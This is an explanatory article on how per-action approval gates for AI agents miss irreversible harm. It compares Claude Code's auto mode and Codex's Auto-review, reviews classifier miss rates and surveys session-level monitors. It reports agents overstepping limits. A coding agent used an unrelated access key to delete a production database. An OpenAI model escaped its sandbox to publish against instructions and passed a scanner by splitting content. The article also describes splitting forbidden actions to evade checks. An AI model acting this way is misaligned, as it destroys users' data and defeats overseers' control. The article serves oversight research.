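# Irreversible harm that approving an AI agent's actions one at a time cannot catch

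## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools, often many in a row. Companies use agents to write code, close IT tickets, screen job applicants and shop on websites. Since these actions change things outside the conversation, operators commonly have a person, a fixed rule or a second AI model approve or block each one before it runs. Some permanent harms get past this check even when it works as intended, because no single action in the chain gives the approver a reason to block it.

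Definitions of an agent vary, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, acknowledges. The common features are some independent planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a command, edit a file or send an email, and ordinary software carries out the request. *AgentTrust* (2026), a proposal for checking such calls, points out that a single call can delete a whole filesystem or send secret keys to an attacker's server. The software returns the result of each call to the model, which picks the next one, and this repeats until the model stops.

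A trajectory is the whole sequence of actions and results in one task. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, write it as τ = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, a_T, o_T), where each a is an action, each o is what the agent observes afterwards, and T is the number of steps. In their experiments, T ranged from 2 to 25. It can be far larger for the models discussed in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which may work on their own for hours, days or even weeks.

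A per-action gate checks each tool call after the model proposes it and before it runs. The gate allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes such a gate for the agent in Google's Chrome browser, using the example of a user who asks for a T-shirt. A planning model reads the shop's page and proposes adding one to the cart. A separate model then compares the proposal with the user's request. If it approves, the browser clicks the button. If it rejects the proposal, the planning model gets feedback and has to propose something else. After repeated failures, the planning model can hand control back to the user.

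### Three kinds of gate

The simplest safeguard is to ask a person to approve each action. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that there always be a human who can deny a tool call. In practice, the software has to decide which calls need approval. The protocol lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes the usual result: a read-only tool may run without a prompt, while a request to delete old files brings up a dialog that lists them. The labels are only hints, so a dishonest developer can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

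Fixed rules work without a person present. They match a proposed command against known dangerous patterns, or against lists of permitted and forbidden tools and sites. *AgentTrust* describes them as fast, cheap, easy to audit and precise on the threats they were written for. Having to think of each threat beforehand is a major limitation.

A second model can judge cases that are hard to write down as rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex users previously had to choose between approving actions frequently and giving the agent full access with little oversight. With auto-review, a separate agent can approve or reject an action in the user's place whenever it would take the coding agent outside its sandbox, the closed-off area where it may work freely. Anthropic offers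 a similar reviewer in its own coding agent, Claude Code. IMDA still prefers fixed rules for higher-risk actions, and recommends models for risks that can take too many forms for a rule to cover, such as harmful content.

Designers choose what information a second model receives, and they often limit it deliberately. Chrome's reviewing model receives only a description of the proposed action and none of the web page, so that hostile text on the page cannot influence it directly. Parker acknowledges that this gives the model less context. The limit is a sensible defense against attackers, but it also removes information that might have shown where a series of actions was heading.

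Products tend to combine fixed lists, a second model and human approval. Chrome checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical services, runs a second model on each proposed action, and is built to stop for the user before a purchase, a payment or a message. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, likewise recommends lists of forbidden actions, a second agent that checks new tasks against policy, and human approval for actions that have high impact or are hard to reverse. It also recommends that designers or operators, never the agent itself, decide when a human must approve.

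The main reason not to ask a person to approve every action is that people cannot keep it up. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and warns that reviewers facing a stream of requests grow tired of alerts or come to trust the machine too readily. Designers therefore have to ration human attention, and an obvious way is by whether an action can be undone. If a gate wrongly lets through an action that someone can undo, the harm is limited to the trouble of undoing it and whatever went wrong in the meantime. If nobody can undo the action, the approval was the last chance to prevent the harm. IMDA therefore asks for human approval before permanent deletions, outgoing communications and payments.

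Dayos, a company whose IT help desk is a case study in IMDA's framework, scored each type of ticket on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. About 60% of tickets, such as password resets, were rated low in severity and fully reversible. The agent handles these with the employee who raised the ticket, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and the release of new software to live systems.

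### What makes an effect irreversible

This arrangement puts a lot of weight on one label, so the label needs a definition.

An effect is reversible when those affected, or the agent's operator, can fully restore the earlier state, as when someone replaces a badly edited file with a copy saved before the edit. An effect is compensable when nobody can erase it but somebody can acceptably offset it. If a shop charges a card by mistake and refunds the money, the customer is short for a few days, but most customers would consider the matter closed. An effect is irreversible when nobody can restore the earlier state or acceptably offset the change. For example, someone who has read an email full of confidential details still knows them even if the sender manages to delete the message.

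The idea of a reversible action is older than AI agents of this kind. In classical research on automated planning, as *POLAR* (2026) recounts, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the initial state. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) define the idea algebraically: an action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world as it was. A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some further action, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee, leads to an acceptable state. They take this middle category from the "saga", a 1987 database design in which the steps of a long transaction have compensating steps to run if something fails later.

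Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a more demanding test for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is to undo the action must already have the authority to write that state back, without needing anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen the change, received it or acted on it. An audit log can supply the record and still fail on the other two counts. From this they build five classes, each with a suggested policy for the gate:

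| Class | When a call belongs to it | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | It changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| Restorable | The conditions for exact restoration hold | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Recovery takes a human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
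| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act without explicit authorisation |

A tool's reversibility class can change. Deleting a file is reversible while a backup exists, but the deletion becomes permanent when the backup expires, even if the agent does nothing further. Waghmare and Sufi therefore accept a "restorable" label that relies on a saved copy only if the operator confirms the copy before the call runs. Otherwise, the call returns to its stricter class. Restoring even a good copy may erase work that a colleague did in the meantime. Similarly, if a mistaken charge made a customer's rent payment bounce, a refund does not resolve the customer's problem with the landlord. IMDA adds that a change may no longer be easy to reverse once it triggers obligations, such as a contract or a sale.

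Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification the same way. Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message. They seem to have different emails in mind. A correction is good enough for a wrong meeting time but does nothing about a leaked list of salaries. Both emails use the same type of tool call, so a gate that classifies actions by tool name will misclassify one of them.

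There is some evidence that the labels are unsettled. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested. Of the 148 ratings in the review, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. Because one co-author did the review with AI help, it can't establish which set was right. But part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see the change and who could carry out the recovery, neither of which can be determined from a tool's name.

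### How every check can pass and the harm still happen

Dhodapkar and Pishori formally state a problem that remains even when every label is correct and every gate applies its policy correctly. Let safe(a_t | context_t) be the verdict on action a_t given its immediate context. The verdict can be "true" for every t from 1 to T while the trajectory τ as a whole violates a safety requirement. If the end state is also irreversible, the harm is permanent, and approving actions one at a time could not have prevented it.

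Suppose an operator lets an agent delete any file that has a backup and any backup more than 30 days old. Each rule is reasonable on its own. Told to free up disk space, the agent deletes a large archive, and the gate allows it because the archive has a backup. The agent then deletes old backups, including the archive's, which is 31 days old, and the gate allows that too. The archive is now permanently lost, even though the gate applied both rules correctly.

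A better rule would fix this example by requiring the agent to check that the original still exists before it deletes a backup. But someone has to think of the combination before they can write the rule. An agent with 20 kinds of action can perform 400 ordered pairs of actions and 3.2 million sequences of five. Most of them are harmless, but nobody is going to write a rule for each harmful one. After running into this problem with one of its long-running models, OpenAI concluded that a safety system must also address the question "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

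This failure differs from a plain error by the gate, in which the danger is visible but the action is approved anyway. For example, an agent asks to delete the live customer database, the dialog names the database, and a tired engineer clicks yes. More attentive reviewers, fewer prompts or a sharper second model would reduce such errors. A rough way to tell the two apart is to imagine giving the same proposal and information to a careful expert with plenty of time. If the expert would refuse, the gate made a plain error. If the expert would reasonably approve, a better judge with the same information wouldn't help, and the check needs either more information or a different design. The boundary varies between gates, because some receive part of the agent's history along with the proposed action, and how much they receive determines which dangers are visible.

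Permanent harm can get through in five ways:

- Composition: steps that are harmless by themselves add up to a harmful whole, as with the archive and its backup.
- Delay: the damage appears long after the step that caused it, when the check on that step is long over.
- Disclosure: information reaches people who should not have it, and nobody can make them forget it.
- Reaction by others: outsiders build on the effect before anyone reverses it, so that undoing the original action no longer undoes the result.
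- Deliberate splitting: someone who knows what the check looks for divides a forbidden action into pieces that each pass.

One trajectory can involve more than one of these. OpenAI tested an internal model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The contest's instructions called for a public submission, but OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model spent about an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published its method. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. No gate approved the publication, so this is not a case of every check passing. The damage was slight, but closing the submission could achieve little once others had used the method. In another incident, the same model got something past a scanner by handling it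 in pieces, and told the user it was doing so.

Some of the cases that follow come from banking, statistics and cloud computing, where people faced these problems without any AI agent and have had time to try remedies and learn their drawbacks. Their experience also helps separate the difficulties that come from AI from those that arise whenever someone judges a long series of actions one at a time.

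## Claude Code's permission prompts and automatic reviewer

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent erased the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, lists the agent as Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. About a day later, PocketOS founder Jer Crane published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He writes that the agent was doing routine work in a test copy of the system when a login credential failed to match. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that key to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete volumes.

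A single request then deleted the volume without a confirmation step. The volume held its own backups, so they were deleted too. The agent had guessed that the volume belonged only to the test system. Its standing instructions ruled out destructive version-control commands that no user had asked for, but such instructions are only text, which a model can fail to follow. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

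On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026), described the restoration as apparently complete. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made through Railway's website, but a deletion sent by a program took effect at once. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to those requests. Crane had good reason to fear the loss was permanent. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, an employee told another customer, who had lost a volume on April 13, that deletions sent by a program were immediate and permanent.

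The deletion was reversible only because Railway held copies that PocketOS neither controlled nor knew about. The lost weekend could at best be compensated for.

Reviewing each action is meant to prevent harm like this. The operation in the request was "volumeDelete", and nobody had asked for a deletion, so a reviewer could have refused it without knowing whose data was on the volume.

### Why people stop reading the prompts

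Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran most commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high rate is not a problem by itself, since most of the commands are harmless and people should approve them. But users had also been switching the prompts off. As of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and most of these users had a rule broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

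Evidence from outside Anthropic suggests the same thing. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described growing less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, so more attention would not have helped much. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains.

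Experienced users seem to have moved from approving Claude Code's steps in advance to watching and stepping in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted it rose from 5% to about 9%. Stepping in works well for a bad edit, which can be undone, but badly for a deleted volume.

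### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most permission prompts with review by a second model. It became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026 and is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. A proposed action passes through up to three layers.

In the first layer, Claude Code runs an action without review if it uses one of a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and search, or if a narrow rule written by the user allows it. Claude Code suspends the user's broadest rules while auto mode is on, because a rule that allows every Python command, for example, would let the most dangerous actions skip the reviewer.

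The second layer allows the agent to create and edit files inside the project folder, again on the assumption that the edits can be reversed. Anthropic reasons that developers can inspect them afterwards in version control, the system that records each saved version of the code.

Everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine, goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. It works in two stages. The first answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the same input and can overturn the block. The default policy has more than twenty rules against actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside and disabling logs. The classifier also decides whether the user authorized the action. For example, a request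 to "clean up my branches" does not authorize a batch deletion.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations, which the agent could use to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and the results of the tool calls, which may contain hostile text. When Anthropic left this material in, the classifier did worse on a test set of actions that went too far. When the classifier received only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

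Auto mode judges one proposed action at a time, but its classifier also considers what the user has said and what the agent has already done. If the agent writes a script and later runs it, the classifier can judge the script's contents from the earlier call. If a user says not to publish code before a review, the classifier blocks later attempts to publish, although Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that this limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation.

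The classifier receives the agent's actions but not their results. When the agent opens a file, for example, the classifier receives the command but not the file's contents. In the earlier example of the archive and its backup, it would receive both deletion commands and might connect them, but it would not receive the directory listing that showed the backup's age and contents.

Auto mode reviews a whole sequence of actions only when a subagent finishes the part of a task that the main agent delegated to it. The classifier then goes through everything the subagent did, but the actions have already run, so it can only attach a warning to the results. Claude Code also goes back to asking the user for approval after three denials in a row or twenty in a session.

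### What the classifier catches and misses

Anthropic's March 2026 evaluation measured false positives on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the full classifier blocked 0.4%. A blocked agent usually finds another route, so most of these errors lead to just one retry.

To measure false negatives, Anthropic collected 52 "overeager" actions from real sessions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized. Employees had denied these actions at the time or someone had flagged them later. The first stage missed 6.6% and the full classifier missed 17%, or about nine of the 52. Because the sample is small, the full classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that somebody noticed, so it would leave out harm that nobody recognized.

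In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes). The agent then tries to overwrite the code's shared history, and the classifier treats the request as permission. In other cases, the user approved something similar earlier, and the classifier wrongly applies that approval to the new action. This weakens the case for fixing per-action review simply by adding memory, because the classifier used the earlier approval to justify the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

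Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got much worse results from a harder test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not, and 81% of the resulting dangerous actions got through. This was partly because 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file. But even among the other 160 actions, which the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues chose the requests for their ambiguity, and they present the result as reflecting a different workload rather than contradicting the 17%. The result is still worrying because people often give vague instructions.

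A command's text also may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. It deletes only those files in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another project with different settings. The paper's alternative, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace, and a model then judges what changed. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the copy.

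Wu and colleagues tested this on 102 tasks in which a project's own tool did hidden damage, each paired with a harmless twin that used the same command. In Claude Code, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced it. Both used an OpenAI model as the judge, so the 62.7% does not measure the classifier that Anthropic ships. When the team gave their own judge the full dialogue but no observed effects, harm fell to 17.6%, but the judge blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, compared with 1% when it had the observed effects. Caper cannot undo anything that has left the sealed copy, and neither of the team's benchmarks includes an adversary who splits a harmful change across several innocent-looking commands.

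### The comparison with human reviewers

This does not show that people would do better. For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

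The testers refused the command 143 times out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused six that the classifier let through, so adding their review to the classifier would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943.

The testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat, which is the best evidence for having a model review each action.

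The exact numbers should be treated with caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The testers also had no projects of their own at stake, and someone guarding their own company's database might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Even if the true human rate were three times as high, auto mode would still be well ahead. Commenting on the study in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that people cannot usefully approve every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past the classifier.

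Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as in the tester study, but users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if auto mode sessions are flagged more often for trivial reasons, their share of serious harm will look smaller.

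Anthropic's figures suggest that human attention could be used to review plans. Users approve 97% of single actions, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. The rejection rate doesn't measure vigilance alone, because users often reject a plan to get a different design, and the rejection option includes a prompt to say what to change. Still, users clearly engage with plans. A plan shows where the steps are heading, which a single command does not, but the agent may depart from it.

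### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

OpenAI has published comparable data for Codex's Auto-review, though without a test of human reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues describe a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. Manual approval would have interrupted users for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

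The two products have different blind spots, as a comparison with OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation shows.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that skip the reviewer | Read-only tools, edits inside the project, actions that a narrow user rule allows | Routine actions that the sandbox and its policy already allow |
| What the reviewer receives | User messages and tool calls | A condensed record that also includes tool results and the agent's visible updates |
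| Denials that stop the agent | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

Invented cases may be easier to recognize than real ones, so the last row does not show that Codex has the better reviewer. Auto-review has more evidence about each action it judges, including what earlier calls returned. But Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could do harm inside the sandbox without triggering a review.

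In another test, the reviewer succeeded if it would reject at least one action in a harmful trajectory, which it did in 96.1% of cases. This points to a strength of checking every step, because a harmful task with ten suspicious steps gives the reviewer ten chances to stop it. The extra chances don't help if no step looks suspicious.

### When the harm takes several steps

In the August study, the vendor swapped in a command that was dangerous by itself. A careful expert who saw only that prompt would have refused it. The study therefore measures how often reviewers make plain errors, and auto mode makes far fewer such errors. It does not measure what happens when every prompt looks reasonable.

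*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation with human reviewers. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are acceptable. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

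They recruited 80 volunteers, gave each of them 12 requests to approve or deny, half of them harmful, and randomly varied nothing about the underlying facts between the two fullest displays. Two-thirds of the harmful requests depended on earlier steps. There were four displays, with 20 people on each:

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
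|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect seems to have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the plain log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so there may be no real effect. For violations that depended on a link across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with each of the fuller displays. The study is small and exploratory. Real reviewers would probably do worse than its participants, who had far more reason for suspicion because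 half of the requests were harmful, while someone at work might see one bad request in a thousand.

With the better displays, people took about twice as long over each decision as with the short description, and they refused more harmless requests. Somebody facing hundreds of prompts a day will not spend half a minute on each. The last display also needs software that tracks where the contents of each file came from, which goes beyond a per-action gate into session-level monitoring.

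Another argument for per-action gates is that very few actions need one. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls made by its business customers' agents and other software built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If irreversible harm came only from calls like these, operators could reserve careful review for about one call in 125.

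The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, not of trajectories. If every call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance that a trajectory of *T* calls contains at least one irreversible call would be 1 − 0.992^*T*, or about 18% for 25 calls and 55% for 100. Real irreversible calls surely cluster in certain kinds of work, so fewer trajectories would contain any, but those that did would contain several. The sample also gives extra weight to tasks with long runs of calls, such as repeated file edits, and some of the calls came from tests or simulations.

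The larger problem is that Anthropic had to judge each call in isolation because, as it acknowledges, it could not reliably link its customers' requests into sessions. Both deletions in the archive example could therefore fall within the reassuring 99.2%.

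## Reading a confidential file and then sending an email

A leak, like the destruction of the archive, can take only two approved actions. Dhodapkar and Pishori give the example of an agent that a user asks to summarize customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads some customers' emails, saves what it finds to a working file and sends the result through an outside email service. The email contains raw customer records along with the summary. The task required reading the records and sending an email, so a gate that checks each call separately would probably approve both.

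The case is simple enough to show exactly what a gate must know in order to stop such a leak.

### A gate without memory

Suppose a gate receives only the proposed call. It is then a function *G* that assigns "allow" or "block" to each call, and the operator wants it to handle three trajectories correctly:

- Read: the agent saves a copy of a confidential file as report.csv, on the same machine. This is harmless.
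- Send: the agent emails a harmless file called report.csv to an outside auditor. This is harmless too.
- Read, then send: the agent saves the confidential file as report.csv and emails report.csv to the auditor. This is a leak.

The gate must set *G*(read) = allow to permit the harmless read and *G*(send) = allow to permit the harmless email. The leak consists of exactly these two calls, so the gate allows it too. The operator can ban the read, ban the email or accept the leak.

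A more sophisticated gate has the same problem, because its only input is the email call, which is identical in both cases. Making the gate random doesn't help either. It would block the email with the same probability *p* whether or not the agent had read a secret, so catching 90% of the leaks would mean blocking 90% of the harmless emails.

The proof requires the two emails to be identical calls. Often they differ, and a reviewer might well recognize a list of salaries in the body of a message. They are identical when the agent attaches a file by name, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, and nearly identical when the agent paraphrases the secret in ordinary words. A gate that opened every attachment would catch more leaks, but it would still need a way to identify these particular rows as confidential, which may depend on where the agent got them.

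### One bit of memory

Computer scientists faced this problem long before AI agents, when people downloaded and ran programs they didn't fully trust. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes a solution called a security automaton, a small machine that follows a program step by step and halts it before any step that the policy forbids.

The automaton in Schneider's first example has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where the program may send any number of messages. Reading a file moves it to "file read", where the program may do anything except send a message. The automaton stores only one bit, its current state. For an agent, the bit would switch from 0 to 1 when the agent reads a confidential file. The gate can now treat the two emails differently, with *G*(send, 0) = allow and *G*(send, 1) = block.

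Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, ranks monitors by how much they record about past events, and proves that monitors that record finer detail can enforce more policies. Gates with no memory rank lowest. A monitor that records which events have happened, but not their order, can enforce any rule of the form "*b* is forbidden once *a* has happened", including the rule that would have saved the archive.

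Hossain and colleagues measured how much a monitor's memory matters. Their monitor records what an agent has done and which files it made from which others. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 scripted violations that depended on earlier steps. It caught 48 without the links between files and 16 without the accumulated record. They also used it as a gate on two small open models, in tasks containing hostile text meant to misdirect the agent. For one model, runs with an unauthorized effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless tasks fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. Each check took about 24 milliseconds and did not require another language model.

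Those results depend on the monitor receiving a complete record of what the tools did. When some of the record was missing, the monitor caught 51 of the 80 violations. Blocking everything it was unsure about then cut the completion of harmless tasks to 76.7%.

One bit is enough to stop the leak, but it also stops an agent that has read a confidential contract from sending harmless emails, such as one to a colleague about lunch. Schneider shows that no monitor can block exactly the emails that carry the secret by watching a single run, because whether information flowed from the contract to the email depends on what the email would have said in another run, with a different contract. An email saying "lunch at one" leaks nothing if the agent would have written it whatever the contract said, but it gives something away if the agent would have written "lunch at two" had the deal fallen through.

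A monitor that reliably prevents leaks therefore has to enforce a stricter rule than "no leaks", and will block some harmless actions. The designs below differ mainly in how many harmless actions they block.

### SafetyDrift's attempt at prediction

Dhodapkar and Pishori's SafetyDrift (March 2026) remembers more than one bit, and tries to predict a violation several steps before it happens. After each step, it updates a state with three parts:

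- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far, on a scale of none, public, internal, sensitive and credentials.
- Tool power is the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far: read-only, file writing, code execution or network access.
- Reversibility is full, partial or none.

Data exposure and tool power can rise but never fall. The three parts have 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, and 12 rules sort these into five risk levels called Safe, Mild, Elevated, Critical and Violated. For example, an agent that has accessed credentials and done nothing else is at the Elevated level. An agent that has accessed sensitive data or credentials, used the network and done something irreversible, such as sending an email, is at the Violated level and stays there.

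To learn how agents move between these levels, Dhodapkar and Pishori wrote 40 tasks, ten each in data handling, system administration, research and communication, and code debugging. They ran Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on them in a simulated environment and collected 357 traces, or recorded trajectories, totaling 2,947 steps. They used 285 traces to estimate the probability of moving from each level to any other in one step, and kept the other 72 for testing.

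The resulting model is an absorbing Markov chain. "Markov" means that the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current level, and "absorbing" means that the chain can enter a level, here Violated, that it can never leave. Multiplying *h* copies of **P**, the table of one-step probabilities, together gives the probabilities after *h* steps. The entry for starting at level *i* and ending at Violated is the chance of a violation within *h* steps.

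A smaller chain shows how this works. Suppose an agent at Safe moves to Mild with probability 0.1 at each step, and an agent at Mild moves to Violated with probability 0.2. Otherwise it stays where it is. Starting from Mild, the agent avoids a violation for five steps with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so the risk is 67%. Starting from Safe, the probabilities develop like this:

| Steps taken | Safe | Mild | Violated |
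|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 21.7% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 26.3% | 14.7% |

The five-step risk is therefore about 15% for an agent at Safe and 67% for one at Mild, even though an agent at Mild hasn't done anything wrong yet. A monitor that tracks the level can step in before the harm happens.

In SafetyDrift's data, the risk depended heavily on the type of task:

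| Type of task | Traces that ended in a violation | Estimated risk within five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 of 100 | 85.1% from Mild, 96.9% from Elevated |
| Data handling | 80 of 100 | 56% to 67%, depending on the level |
| System administration | 4 of 90 | Below 5% from any level |
| Code debugging | 2 of 67 | Below 5% from any level |

The monitor therefore uses a separate chain for each type of task and intervenes when the estimated risk passes a threshold. On the 72 test traces, it detected 36 of the 38 violations (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps ahead, and raised false alarms on 4 of the 34 harmless traces (11.8%). A language model that judged each step without seeing the others detected 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2% of the harmless traces. Showing it the three latest actions increased detection to 57.9% but also increased false alarms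 to 47.1%.

### Problems with the SafetyDrift result

Dhodapkar and Pishori report that every unsupervised agent will eventually violate safety. This follows from how they set up the chain, so we learn little about agents from it. Nothing leads out of Violated, and every other level has some chance of leading there, so the probability of a violation must reach 100% with unlimited steps. The same is true of the small chain above, where the risk starting from Safe reaches 86% after 25 steps.

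The chain has no way for the agent to finish its task. If the agent in the small chain also had a 0.1 chance of completing its task at each step, its chance of ever violating, starting from Safe, would fall from 100% to one in three. In the actual data, 171 of the 357 traces ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that real agents complete their tasks and stop, and that the risk over a limited number of steps is what matters in practice.

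The 94.7% is harder to interpret than it looks because the monitor and the answer key use the same 12 rules. A trace counts as a violation when its state reaches Violated under those rules, and the monitor tracks that same state. The language model was asked a vaguer question, whether a step was a safety violation, and its answers were marked wrong whenever they differed from the answer key. Some of the answers marked wrong could therefore be reasonable disagreements with the rules.

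The labels also don't depend on what the agent sent. An agent that calls the email tool after accessing sensitive data counts as a violator, even if it removed the private details from its report first. Dhodapkar and Pishori accept that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks. "100 of 100" may therefore mean little more than that all 100 agents read something sensitive and then sent something. That is close to the event that Schneider's two-state automaton blocks.

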